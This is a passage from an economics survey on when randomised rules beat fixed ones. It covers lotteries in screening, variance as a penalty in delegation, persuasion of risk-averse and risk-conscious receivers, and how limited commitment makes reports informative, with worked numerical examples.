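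Gauthier and Laroque also claim that random incomes can be worthwhile for the most risk-averse people, but their example does not support this. In it, people have utility ln(c + θ), where c is after-tax income and θ is income from other sources. The scheme raises the average after-tax income of those with the lowest θ but makes their income riskier. A sure raise of the same size would also be incentive compatible, and it cannot help because the schedule in place is already the best fixed schedule. With logarithmic utility, the added risk makes the outcome worse. At the cut-off they recommend, their formula for the gain gives about −0.031, not the 0.0265 they report.

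Small risks of this kind can produce a gain only if some of the better-off are more risk-averse than the worst-off, as in the original argument for random taxes. Gauthier and Laroque also cite Strausz's counterexample as a precedent for giving the lottery to the more risk-averse type, but in his 2004 text the less risk-averse type gets the lottery.

### Turning a lottery back into fixed rules

Bunching makes a gain from lotteries possible but does not guarantee one. Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, proves a "purification lemma" that rules out a gain from many lotteries whether or not there is bunching.

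The seller's buyers again value an item at 2 or 1 with equal probability, but they are now risk-neutral. She sells to eager buyers with probability 0.7 for an average payment of 1, and to reluctant buyers with probability 0.4 for an average payment of 0.4. Both types are willing to tell the truth, and she earns 0.7 on average.

She could run this scheme by drawing one number between 0 and 1 and selling to a buyer if the number is below his probability. If the number is below 0.4, both types get the item. If it is between 0.4 and 0.7, only eager buyers do, and above 0.7 nobody does. These cases correspond to the fixed rules of a price of 1, a price of 2 and no sale, which earn 1, 1 and 0. Their weighted average is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The scheme is a mixture of fixed rules, so it cannot earn more than the best of them.

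The lemma generalises this example. It assumes that payoffs are linear in money and that higher types gain more from an increase in the allocation, such as a larger quantity or a better product. It also assumes that higher types receive better lotteries in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that a higher type is at least as likely as a lower type to exceed any given level.

The principal draws one percentile and gives each type the outcome at that percentile of its lottery. Each percentile therefore defines a fixed rule. Under the dominance condition, the outcome under each rule never falls as the type rises, so suitable payments make the rule incentive compatible. The principal's payoff from the lotteries is the average of her payoffs from these fixed rules, so at least one of them gives her a payoff at least as high as the lotteries do.

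In Strausz's example, the lotteries are not ordered this way. Type 1 produces 2.75 for certain, while type 2 produces 2 at low percentiles and 3.33 at high ones. At a low draw, type 2 therefore produces less than type 1, and no payments can make that rule incentive compatible. The auditor's lotteries also fail the condition. If one lottery dominated another, every bank would prefer it, but all her reports have to be worth the same.

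Yang also shows that the textbook condition Strausz refuted does hold for some principals. Suppose the principal wants revenue, or a mix of revenue and welfare that never favours higher types. If an agent's aversion to risk in the allocation falls with his type at every level, a fixed rule is best among all rules, even if it involves bunching. A fixed rule is also best if his aversion never falls with his type, and the principal then needs to offer only the top allocation at a suitable price. Strausz's and Vieira's principals do not fit this description, because both have a direct interest in the agent's type. Strausz's principal, for example, values a unit from type 1 ten times as much as one from type 2.

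Each of these results relies on an assumption that fails in some case where lotteries pay:

| Result | Condition for a fixed rule to be best | Case where lotteries pay | What fails there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strausz | Payoffs linear in money, no bunching | The firm with two types | The best fixed rule bunches |
| Sher | Listener's payoff concave in the speaker's utility | Three possible loan decisions | For some borrowers, the lender's payoff dips in the middle |
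| Hellwig | Utilitarian aim, risk aversion never rising with ability | Random support for low earners | Able people are the more risk-averse |
| Yang's lemma | Payoffs linear in money, lotteries ordered by dominance | Possibly-final offers | Buyers are averse to risk in their net gain |

The original audit has neither payments nor evidence. If the auditor could charge a fee worth exactly as much to the bank as a top score, she could offer a score of 1 with the fee or a score of 0 without it. Both options would be worth 0 to every bank. If banks told the truth when indifferent, each would get the score it deserves, and the auditor would get the first-best payoff of 1 without a lottery.

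## Variance in place of payment when the agent's ideal action depends on the facts

A fee would have helped the auditor by making a flattering report expensive. Risk can also discourage a flattering report, but it may harm the principal as well as the agent.

The banks all wanted the top score, but other agents have less extreme aims, like the manager who wants a project only somewhat larger than head office does. Economists call the principal's problem in such cases delegation, because she often does best to let the agent choose within limits. In the standard model, the state θ lies between 0 and 1. The principal's ideal action is θ and the agent's is θ + b, where b is a known positive bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal, and the principal can fully commit to her rule.

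### Variance as a fine

Suppose a report leads to a lottery over actions with mean m and variance σ². Someone whose ideal action is t then has an expected loss of

E[(a − t)²] = (m − t)² + σ².

To see why, write a − t as (a − m) + (m − t) and square the sum. The cross term, 2(a − m)(m − t), averages to zero because a − m does, and the average of (a − m)² is the variance.

Each unit of variance therefore adds one unit to the agent's loss in every state, just as a fine would. Since all types dislike variance equally, the principal cannot separate them by their tolerance for risk, the way Miller and colleagues' head office does. But types differ in how much they want a high mean, so she can separate them by attaching more variance to reports that lead to a high mean.

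If the state is θ and the agent reports r, he expects to lose (m(r) − θ − b)² + σ²(r). For honesty to be his best choice, a small change in r must not help him, so the derivative with respect to r must be zero at r = θ. This gives

(σ²)′(θ) = 2(θ + b − m(θ)) × m′(θ).

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that a rule is incentive compatible exactly when it satisfies the integral form of this condition and its mean never falls as the reported state rises. The variance must also be nonnegative, so the principal can use it to penalize the agent but not to reward him.

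Under this condition, the principal can avoid variance by giving the agent his ideal action, which makes the bracket zero, or by ignoring his report and keeping the mean constant. If the mean is below his ideal and rises with his report, the variance must rise too.

For example, let b = 0.25 and suppose the principal wants the mean action to equal her own ideal in every state. The variance must then rise at a rate of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so she can set it at 0.5θ. In state 0.4, the agent's ideal is 0.65, and some of his options are:

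| Report | Mean action | Variance | Agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| 0.4 (the truth) | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.263 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

He could get his ideal action on average by reporting 0.65, but the extra variance would cost him more than he gained.

However, the principal also bears the variance. If all states are equally likely, she expects to lose 0.25 under this rule, but only 0.083 if she always takes the action 0.5 without asking the agent. Variance hurts both parties, whereas a payment only moves money between them, which is why He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, compare variance to burning money.

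### Why a cap usually does better

Goltsman and colleagues find the best rule when all states are equally likely. They call the problem arbitration because a third party makes a binding decision, which in their model serves the uninformed side. If b is below 1/2, the best rule lets the agent choose any action up to 1 − b and uses no lotteries. If b is higher, it is best to take the action 1/2 whatever the agent says.

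With b = 0.25, the cap is 0.75. The agent takes his ideal action in states up to 0.5 and the action 0.75 in higher states. The principal's expected loss is 0.042, half what she would lose without asking him.

She might try to improve on this by lowering the mean action by 0.05 in states below 0.4. The incentive condition then requires a variance of 0.1θ in those states. She must also keep the variance at 0.0425 for every report above 0.4, because if she removed it, agents in states slightly below 0.4 would overstate.

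| State | Mean action under the cap | Principal's loss | Lowered mean action | Variance | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.063 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.75 | 0.043 | 0.105 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

Averaged over all states, she gains 0.009 from the lower mean and loses 0.034 from the variance. She is better off in the lowest states but worse off in every higher one.

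No other use of lotteries does better. Let L(θ) be the agent's expected loss when he reports honestly. It changes with the state at the rate 2(θ + b − m), and the principal's expected loss in state θ is L + 2b(m − θ) − b². Combining these facts and integrating by parts, we find that her expected loss under any incentive compatible rule exceeds her loss under the cap by

bL(0) + bL(1 − 2b) + ∫ L(θ) dθ − 2 ∫ m(θ)(1 − b − θ) dθ,

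where the first integral runs from 0 to 1 − 2b and the second from 1 − 2b to 1. The first three terms cannot be negative because L is never negative. In the second integral, the factor 1 − b − θ averages zero and falls as θ rises. Since m never falls, that integral cannot be positive. The whole expression is therefore at least zero.

If the states are not equally likely, the factor 1 − b − θ becomes 1 − F(θ) − bf(θ), where F(θ) is the probability that the state is at most θ and f is the density. The argument still works if this factor never rises with θ and b is below the average state, but the cap is generally at a different level. Kováč and Mylovanov's theorem on fixed rules, in *Stochastic Mechanisms In Settings Without Monetary Transfers*, also relies on a regularity condition.

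If the distribution is irregular, a cap may no longer be best, but another fixed menu can be. In an example from *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026), the bias is 0.1 and the principal's ideal action is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. If she offers only these two actions, the agent chooses the right one each time, whereas the best cap would leave her with an expected loss of 0.005.

Earlier, the principal with quadratic loss who gained from lotteries faced an agent much more averse to risk at low actions than she was. In this model, their losses have the same curvature, so variance raises her loss exactly as much as his.

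### When risk costs the principal less

Lotteries can nevertheless approach the first-best, as they do in Kováč and Mylovanov's example. This happens, for instance, if the principal's loss is the distance |a − θ|, while the agent's is the square of his distance. Under the earlier rule with b = 0.25, the action has a mean of θ and a variance of 0.5θ. The principal can create this variance with rare but very large errors. With probability p, the action misses θ by D, equally often above and below, and otherwise it equals θ. The variance is pD², so p must be 0.5θ/D², and her expected loss is pD, or 0.5θ/D. With equally likely states, her average loss is 0.025 if D = 10 and 0.0025 if D = 100, compared with 0.1875 under the best cap. Like the huge orders in Strausz's example, these lotteries require actions far outside the useful range.

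Risk can also do the principal little harm because it falls on something the principal cares little about. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), the agent has information about several decisions, and the two parties may weight them differently. If each party's loss is a weighted sum of squared distances, an optimal rule puts all its randomness in a decision that the principal weights least.

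Suppose there is a second decision on which both parties have the same ideal, known only to the agent. He cares about it as much as the first, but the principal gives it a weight of w. She can take her ideal action in the first decision and add a variance of 0.5θ to the second. Her expected loss is then 0.25w, which is lower than the cap's 0.042 if w is below one sixth. Shifting the second decision away from its ideal by a fixed amount would give her the same expected loss, but the agent could undo the shift by misreporting the ideal, whereas he cannot undo a lottery.

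Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a principal who proposes policies to an agent with a veto. A veto leaves the policy at 0. The principal's ideal policy is 1, and the agent's ideal is private. The agent's loss is quadratic, so he dislikes variance. If the principal's loss is linear, she cares only about the average policy, as long as no policy exceeds 1. She can then use variance to penalize the agent without making herself worse off.

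She could offer only the policy 1, which the agent accepts if his ideal is above 0.5. Adding a sure policy of 0.5 would attract agents with ideals between 0.25 and 0.5, but those between 0.5 and 0.75 would also switch to it from 1. She could instead replace the sure policy with a lottery that gives 0.2 with probability 0.625 and 1 otherwise. The lottery also has a mean of 0.5, but its variance is 0.15. An agent with an ideal of 0.4 expects to lose 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16 from the lottery, the same as he loses from a policy of 0. An agent with an ideal of 0.6 is indifferent between the lottery and a policy of 1. Only agents with ideals between 0.4 and 0.6 choose the lottery.

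The principal benefits if more agents have ideals just below 0.5 than just above it. Suppose 20% of agents have ideals between 0.25 and 0.5 and 30% between 0.5 and 0.75, but 12% have ideals between 0.4 and 0.5 and only 8% between 0.5 and 0.6. The sure policy of 0.5 would lower the average policy by 0.05, while the lottery would raise it by 0.02. Kartik and colleagues suggest that such lotteries exist in politics, for example when a judicial nominee's record is too short to make their ideology clear.

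The example depends on a local dip in an otherwise rising density. Kartik and colleagues also prove that under two more familiar conditions, a fixed menu is best and no lottery improves on it. If the density of the agent's ideal decreases from 0 to 1, the principal should let him choose any policy in that range. If the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, as with normal and uniform distributions, a principal with linear or quadratic loss should offer every policy from some minimum up to 1.

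### When the principal does not know the odds

He and colleagues return to the quadratic model with a constant bias, but assume that the principal knows only the range of possible states, and no longer how likely each one is. She judges a rule by its regret, which is how much more she loses than she would if she knew the state, and wants the largest expected regret in any state to be as small as possible. Since she would lose nothing if she knew the state, her regret equals her loss.

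Without randomizing, she can let the agent choose freely, which gives a regret of b² in every state where he gets his ideal action, or always take the action 1/2, which gives a regret of 1/4 at the extremes. He et al. prove that no deterministic rule beats the better of these two. When b = 1/2, both have a worst-case regret of 1/4. Suppose instead that she sets the action to 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose any action from 1/2 to 1. The fixed action does badly in high states and letting the agent choose does badly in low ones, so mixing them reduces the worst-case regret to 3/16.

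The best rule reduces it further, to 0.166. Its means and variances are:

| State | Mean action | Variance | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.166 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.166 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.166 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.166 |

The mean stops rising at state 0.5, where the agent's ideal action is 1, the highest action the principal could want. Raising the mean further would benefit only agents whose ideal action is above 1.

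To carry out the rule, the principal always allows the action 0.41 and excludes actions between 0.41 and 0.59. Sometimes she also allows an interval of higher actions, with lower and upper limits drawn at random. The researchers compare this with firms that keep a project at its current level until it clears a hurdle and then release much larger sums.

The gain from randomizing depends heavily on the bias b. The best random rule has a worst-case regret of (b − (b/2)e^(1 − 1/b))². At b = 0.25, this is 0.0594, compared with 0.0625 for the best fixed rule. At b = 0.1, the two regrets differ by about one part in eight thousand.

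Randomness has a different purpose here. The agent sees the available actions before he chooses, so he bears no risk in choosing. The rule would have the same effect whatever his attitude to risk, provided he preferred actions closer to his ideal. A mixture of fixed menus cannot beat the best of them on average, but its worst case can be better than that of any single menu, because different menus fail in different states. The researchers also prove that lotteries drawn after the report cannot improve on this random choice of menus, so the principal gains nothing more from the agent's dislike of risk.

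Under the distribution that is worst for the principal, 1 − F(θ) − bf(θ) is zero for θ between 0 and 1 − b, so changing the mean action there does not affect her expected loss. With b = 1/2, she could do as well against this distribution by always taking the action 0.41, and she randomises only because she cannot rule out other distributions.

Jia finds a similar result for a principal who knows only the average state and nothing else about the distribution. If the bias is below that average, the principal should draw a cap at random, announce it and let the agent choose any action up to it. This guarantees her a higher payoff than any fixed cap does.

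Variance can still serve as a fine when the agent responds too little to the facts. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) consider an agent who agrees with the principal in one middling state but wants less extreme actions than she does in other states. If she offered the agreed action without risk, agents in more extreme states would be too tempted to report the middling state. The best rule therefore gives moderate reports the most variance, and randomises even in the state where both want the same action.

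### Noise in recommendations and ratings

Goltsman and colleagues also study a mediator who can recommend an action but cannot force the principal to take it. The best mediator must randomise whenever b is below 1/2, although the best arbitrator never does. With b = 0.25, the mediator can recommend 0.25 if the agent reports a state below 1/6. For higher reports, the mediator recommends 0.58 nine times out of ten and 0.25 otherwise. When the principal hears 0.25, she cannot tell whether the state is below or above 1/6, but the average state in these cases is exactly 0.25, so she is willing to follow the recommendation.

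Her expected loss is 0.0625, compared with 0.083 without communication and 0.042 under the binding cap. The noise works by changing what she believes, not by making the agent afraid of risk. His report depends only on whether he prefers 0.25 or 0.58, because the small chance of getting 0.25 after a high report does not change which one he prefers.

In *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao 2026), the principal randomises what others learn about the agent. The principal, such as a school or a product certifier, wants agents to invest in quality. Each agent privately knows his ability θ, and we can let quality q cost him q²/(2θ). Employers or buyers see only the rating and pay an amount equal to the quality they expect. If the principal publishes every quality, an agent with ability 0.3 chooses quality 0.3. If she publishes only qualities above a minimum standard, and the market pays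 nothing for unrated agents, he is willing to meet a standard as high as 0.6.

A random rating lets the principal set a higher standard. Suppose everyone who meets the standard gets a pass, but the principal publishes the exact quality only some of the time. A weak agent then benefits from being mistaken for a stronger one. If this raises his expected pay to 0.7, he will meet a standard of up to 0.65. The principal can also get strong agents to invest more, because they want to stand out when their quality is published. But the random rating weakens incentives for agents of medium ability.

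Xiao shows that randomness is useful when the density of ability is decreasing and sufficiently log-convex, which roughly means that middling ability is scarce. If the density is increasing or log-concave, a fixed rating with a minimum standard is best. The agents in this model care only about their average pay, so random pay does not act as a fine. The principal's promise is also easier to keep than the auditor's. Once an agent has chosen his quality, the principal's payoff no longer depends on the rating he receives, so she has no reason to tamper with the draw.

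## When the risk-averse party is the one being persuaded

In the ratings example, the principal randomised what employers or buyers would learn, and they decided how to respond. Models of persuasion have the same structure. A sender, such as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, commits to a rule for her messages, and the receiver chooses the action. The sender therefore cannot threaten a risk-averse receiver with a random action, and can only influence how uncertain he is when he chooses.

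### Risk aversion as a higher threshold

Suppose an investor can keep 1 unit of money or put it into a project that returns 4 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. His utility from an amount x is x^k. If he thinks the project is good with probability μ, investing gives him an expected utility of μ × 4^k, and keeping the money gives him a utility of 1. He therefore invests if μ is at least 4^(−k).

A promoter wants an investor to invest whether or not the project is good, and 20% of projects are good. The investor's threshold is the lowest probability of a good project at which he will invest. Her best rule, like the prosecutor's, recommends every good project and just enough bad ones to leave him exactly at that threshold when he hears a recommendation. He therefore invests with probability 0.2 divided by the threshold.

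| k | Threshold belief | Probability that he invests | Share of bad projects recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The threshold rises with risk aversion for other utility functions too. If we set the utility of 0 at 0 and the utility of 4 at 1, the threshold is the utility of keeping the 1 unit. By Pratt's theorem, a more risk-averse investor's utility is a concave function of a less risk-averse one's, and such a function can only raise the threshold.

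The investor's risk aversion hurts the promoter because she is selling the risky option, but it would help someone selling the safe one. Suppose 80% of projects are good and a savings bank wants the investor to keep his money. With the best rule, the bank succeeds 27% of the time if he is risk-neutral, 40% if k = 0.5 and 68% if k = 0.25.

The standard theory of persuasion still applies when the receiver is risk-averse in the usual sense. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) emphasises that such a receiver still maximises expected utility. His utility is concave in money, but the value he puts on each action is linear in his beliefs. Risk aversion changes only which beliefs lead to which action.

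### Asking the receiver for his type

The promoter needs to know the investor's threshold to design her rule. If she doesn't know it, she could try asking him. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) describes the procedure. The sender offers a menu with one rule for each type of receiver. The receiver reports his type before the sender sees the state, and she then draws a message from the rule for that type.

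Suppose half of investors are risk-neutral and half are cautious, with k = 0.5, and again 20% of projects are good. If the promoter could recognise each type, investors would invest 60% of the time on average. But the rule meant for a risk-neutral investor leaves him just willing to invest, so he gains nothing from it. The cautious investor's rule recommends fewer bad projects, so the risk-neutral investor would claim to be cautious.

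No menu gets around this. Let x be the probability that the project is good and the cautious investor invests, and y the probability that it is bad and he invests. A good project raises his utility by 1 and a bad one lowers it by 1, so x must be at least y. For the risk-neutral investor, the corresponding gain and loss are 3 and 1, so he could get 3x − y by claiming to be cautious. To give him that much under his own rule, the promoter must limit his probability of investing to 0.8 − 3x + y. The average over the two types is then at most

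0.5(x + y) + 0.5(0.8 − 3x + y) = 0.4 − (x − y),

which cannot exceed 0.4. She can reach 0.4 without asking anything, by using the cautious investor's rule for everyone.

*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) proves a general result of this kind for a receiver with two actions. He gets ω − r if he acts and 0 if he doesn't, where ω is the state and r is his type, which only he knows. The sender cares about whether he acts and may also care about his payoff. For any menu of message rules she could offer him, a single rule that sends the same messages to every type would serve her equally well.

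The proof treats the receiver's expected payoff as a function of his cost r. If he picks a rule under which he acts with probability q, an increase in r lowers his payoff by q times that increase. Each rule therefore gives a straight line with slope −q. Since each type picks his best rule, his payoff from the menu is the upper envelope of these lines, which is convex. Its slope determines how often each type acts, so the curve also determines the sender's payoff. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single rule can produce any convex curve lying between the payoffs from no information and full information. They use this result to show that a government that censors the media would gain nothing by also restricting each reader to one outlet of his choice.

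Even without asking, the sender may learn the receiver's type from what he does. An investor who invests when he thinks the project has a 25% chance of being good cannot be the cautious type. The sender learns this too late to use it with that investor, but it can help with later ones. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a sender facing a long series of decisions by receivers who also consult a source she cannot see, such as a review site. She knows their utilities but not what the source tells them.

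She varies the belief that her messages create and records how often receivers act. As that belief moves from favouring one action to favouring the other, the frequency changes in jumps. Each jump marks the point where one of the hidden messages stops being decisive, and the size of the jump shows how likely that message is in each state. Over T rounds, her total loss compared with a sender who knows the source grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average loss per round tends to zero. In the investor example, a similar search would reveal risk aversion, since a jump at a belief of 0.5 would mean that k = 0.5.

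### When a menu does reveal something

Kolotilin and colleagues find that with two states, a menu never achieves more than a common rule, even if investors differ in their risk aversion. A menu can achieve more when there are three states, because risk aversion then affects how an investor compares one bad outcome with another.

We can adapt their example to hidden risk aversion. Let a project return 4 with probability 0.1, 0.64 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.3. A fund gains 1 whenever a cautious investor invests but loses 1 whenever a risk-neutral one does, perhaps because risk-neutral investors are quicker to withdraw. The two types are equally common. The fund offers a choice of two advisers, who both recommend every project that returns 4:

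- Adviser A also recommends four fifths of the projects that return 0.64.
- Adviser B also recommends one third of the projects that return 0.

| | Cautious investor's gain | Risk-neutral investor's gain | Probability of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 0.004 | 0.127 | 0.58 |
| Adviser B | 0 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

The cautious investor strictly prefers A and the risk-neutral one strictly prefers B. Getting 0.64 instead of 1 reduces the cautious investor's utility only a fifth as much as losing everything would, while for the risk-neutral investor the fraction is more than a third. The fund earns 0.5 × 0.58 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.19. With a common rule, the fund could not earn more than zero, because any message that persuades the cautious investor also persuades the risk-neutral one.

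Here the sender does learn the receiver's attitude to risk, and the receiver strictly prefers to choose honestly, as in Miller and colleagues' budgeting scheme. But the fund gains from the menu only because it wants the two types to behave differently. The promoter wanted everyone to invest, so would not have gained from such a menu.

A menu can also help when the receiver has more than two actions. In an example from *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2021), a seller controls what a buyer learns about quality and wants to sell as many units as possible. The buyer can buy 0, 1 or 2 units at 10/3 each. One unit is worth 4(θ + ω) to him and two are worth 7(θ + ω), where θ is his private taste and ω is the quality. His taste is 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6 with equal probability, and quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

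The argument used for two actions fails here because the buyer's payoff no longer determines how much he buys. A small increase in θ raises his payoff at a rate of 4 times his probability of buying one unit plus 7 times his probability of buying two. A 70% chance of buying one unit and a 40% chance of buying two both give a rate of 2.8, but the seller sells 0.7 units on average in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

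In the best menu, the seller tells the buyer with the lowest taste to buy nothing both when quality is very low and when it is very high. Giving him the same message in both cases makes his messages less useful to keener buyers, who would otherwise claim to have a low taste. The seller sells less under any rule that sends everyone the same messages.

Candogan and Strack also show how much a sender can lose by not asking for the receiver's type. If her payoffs are never negative, she can take the rule for the type that contributes most to her payoff and use it for everyone. With n types, this guarantees her at least 1/n of what she would get from the best menu, and in some problems no common rule does better. In their example, all types have the same preferences, but the sender wants a different action from each. Every type is then indifferent between all the rules on the menu, so the sender,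 like the auditor, has to assume that an indifferent party tells the truth.

### Receivers whose caution depends on their beliefs

In most research on receivers who depart from expected utility, the sender already knows the receiver's attitude to risk and tailors her messages to exploit it. She does not extract any information from him.

Anunrojwong and colleagues call a receiver risk-conscious if the value he puts on an action may be nonlinear in his beliefs. Their main example is a customer who cannot see how long a queue is. He joins if

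expected wait + 2.5 × standard deviation of the wait ≤ 7.5.

Service times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 unit of time, so a customer with n people ahead of him faces a wait with a mean and a variance of n + 1. If he knew n, he would join only if there were at most two people ahead of him. The service provider sees the queue and wants as many customers as possible to join.

For an expected-utility customer, the provider would need only two messages, "join" and "leave". If joining is best after each of two messages, it is still best when he knows only that one of them was sent, because the value of joining is then an average of its values after the two messages. A risk-conscious customer may change his mind. The best scheme for this queue has four different messages that lead him to join:

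| Message | What the customer believes | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Join 1 | 76% nobody ahead, 24% four ahead | 1.97 |
| Join 2 | 59% nobody ahead, 41% three ahead | 2.24 |
| Join 3 | 64% one ahead, 36% three ahead | 2.72 |
| Join 4 | 93% two ahead, 7% three ahead | 3.07 |

After each message, the customer is only just willing to join. Join 1 indicates a wait that is short on average but very uncertain, while Join 4 indicates one that is longer but more predictable. If the provider merged these two messages and each was equally likely, the wait would have a mean of about 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.1, giving a total of 7.7. The customer would then leave, because he dislikes uncertainty in itself and not knowing which message applied would add to it.

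With these messages, customers always join when fewer than four people are ahead and sometimes join when there are four. The scheme pairs the longest of these queues with the shortest, and intermediate lengths with each other. In practice, the provider could simply announce the expected wait.

Nonlinear preferences can also make persuasion far more effective. Anunrojwong and colleagues call it full persuasion when the receiver takes the sender's preferred action in every state. Their example has four equally likely states, and the receiver acts only if he is at least two thirds sure of any one of states 0, 1 and 2. The sender always wants him to act. She names the true state if it is 0, 1 or 2, and names one of those three at random if it is state 3. He is then 75% sure of the state she named, so he always acts. With only two messages, she could get him to act at most three eighths of the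 time.

If the sender told the receiver nothing, he would not act. An expected-utility receiver could not both act after every message and decline to act without one, because if acting is best after every message, it is also best under his prior beliefs. More generally, when the sender wants the same action in every state, she can fully persuade the receiver exactly when his prior is an average of beliefs at which he would take that action.

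The receiver in this example could also be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. He might pay 2/3 to enter a contest and then guess whether the state is 0, 1 or 2, winning 1 if he is right. Acting then means entering the contest, and he bases his later guess on which of the three messages he receives. Anunrojwong and colleagues note that later decisions often make a receiver look risk-conscious. Evidence that persuasion works this way would therefore not show that people violate expected utility theory.

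### Judging actions by their worst outcomes

*Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) studies a receiver who judges each action by its conditional value at risk, the average payoff in the worst fraction r of cases. At r = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a smaller r means a more cautious receiver.

Let r be one half, and suppose that the receiver can have 5.5 for certain or take an action that pays 0, 6 or 10 depending on the state. From one message, he learns that the action will pay 6. From another, he learns that it will pay 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The worst half of outcomes after the second message consists of the 20% chance of 0 and a further 30% chance of 10, which average 6, so he acts after either message. If the sender instead merges the two messages in equal proportions, the payoffs are 0, 6 and 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5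 and 0.4. The worst half then averages 4.8, so he takes the certain 5.5.

The failure has a simple structure. Conditional value at risk is the largest value, over all thresholds b, of

b − E[max(b − payoff, 0)] / r.

For a fixed b, this expression is linear in the receiver's beliefs, and the best b is always one of the possible payoffs. In the example, the best b is 6 after one message and 10 after the other. Chen proves that the sender can safely merge messages that share the same recommended action and best b. The sender therefore needs at most one message for each such pair, and can find the best scheme by solving a linear program whose size grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

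The result extends to other preferences that are the maximum of a listed set of linear functions. If the functions are given by a compact rule instead of a list, finding the best scheme can be NP-hard. Chen assumes throughout that the sender knows r, so the extra messages give the receiver more information but don't give the sender any information about him.

Information may also change a receiver's attitude to risk. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (Liu, 2026) models a receiver who revises how he weighs risks after learning the state, while keeping his later judgements consistent with his earlier ones. The sender chooses her messages to steer this revision. In Liu's application, a reinsurer can sometimes lower its expected losses by designing what an insurer learns before they share a risk. The reinsurer changes how the insurer assesses the risk, but again does not ask the insurer to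 reveal anything.

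## Whether the agent can be relied on to answer informatively

Unlike the reinsurer, who controls what the insurer learns, the auditor has to ask the banks for information. The rule that earns her 0.667 leaves every bank indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so a bank may answer honestly, but it could equally answer at random.

### What a fully committed rule guarantees

Under the auditor's best rule, a bank expects a utility of 1/3 whatever it says, so every way of answering is an equilibrium. Her payoff varies widely between them:

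| How banks answer | Auditor's payoff |
|---|---|
| Truthfully | 0.667 |
| Always "low" | 0.578 |
| At random, with "high" 40% of the time | 0.560 |
| Always "high" | 0.533 |
| Each type names the other | 0.444 |

Only truthful answers earn her more than the 0.6 she gets without asking. If some banks are honest and the others answer at random, as in the third row, she gains from asking only if more than 37.5% are honest.

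Iakovlev judges a rule by its guarantee, which is the principal's payoff in the worst equilibrium. He proves that when the agent's preferences are state-independent, no fully committed rule guarantees more than the no-communication payoff. If one report is worth more to the agent than any other, every type sends it and the principal learns nothing. If several reports tie for best, any way of choosing among them is an equilibrium, including one that ignores the state. In that equilibrium, the principal applies the same mixture of lotteries in every state, and some fixed action is at least as good for the principal.

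A principal with no commitment at all has the same problem. If she ignores the agent's messages, he has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, she is right to ignore them.

The proof does not apply to Miller and colleagues' head office, which can make honesty strictly better because its divisions differ in their tolerance for risk. The auditor needs another remedy, and Iakovlev proposes that the auditor commit less.

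### How discretion makes reports informative

His simplest example has a high and a low type, and the agent's utility equals the action. With probability 1/2 the principal must follow her rule, which is to take action 0 if the agent reports "low" and action 1 if the agent reports "high". Otherwise she does what she thinks best. Her preferred action rises with her belief that the type is high, from 0 when she is sure it is low to 1 when she is sure it is high.

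Let a(low) and a(high) be the actions she would freely choose after each report. If agents send both reports, the two must be worth the same:

½ × 0 + ½ × a(low) = ½ × 1 + ½ × a(high), so a(low) − a(high) = 1.

Actions lie between 0 and 1, so a(low) must be 1 and a(high) must be 0. She chooses these actions only if she is certain that "low" comes from the high type and "high" from the low type. So in the only equilibrium where both reports are used, each type reports the other type, and she learns the state exactly.

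| | Report "low" | Report "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Action if the rule binds | 0 | 1 |
| Action if the principal is free | 1 | 0 |
| Agent's expected utility | ½ | ½ |

The reversed labels do not matter. If she swapped the rule's two answers, each type would tell the truth.

Discretion works because it makes the value of a report depend on which agents send it. Under full commitment, a report leads to the same lottery whether agents answer honestly or at random. With discretion, if agents answered at random, the principal would learn nothing and, when free to choose, would take the same action after either report. Because the rule favours "high", every agent would then switch to "high". Agents keep using both reports only if the principal's free choices favour "low" enough to offset the rule, which happens only if "low" is good news about the agent's type.

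How much she learns depends on the probability that the rule binds. If that probability were 0.4, her free choices would have to differ by only 2/3, which less informative reports can achieve. If it were 0.6, they would have to differ by 1.5, which is impossible, so everyone would report "high".

### Making the discretion rare

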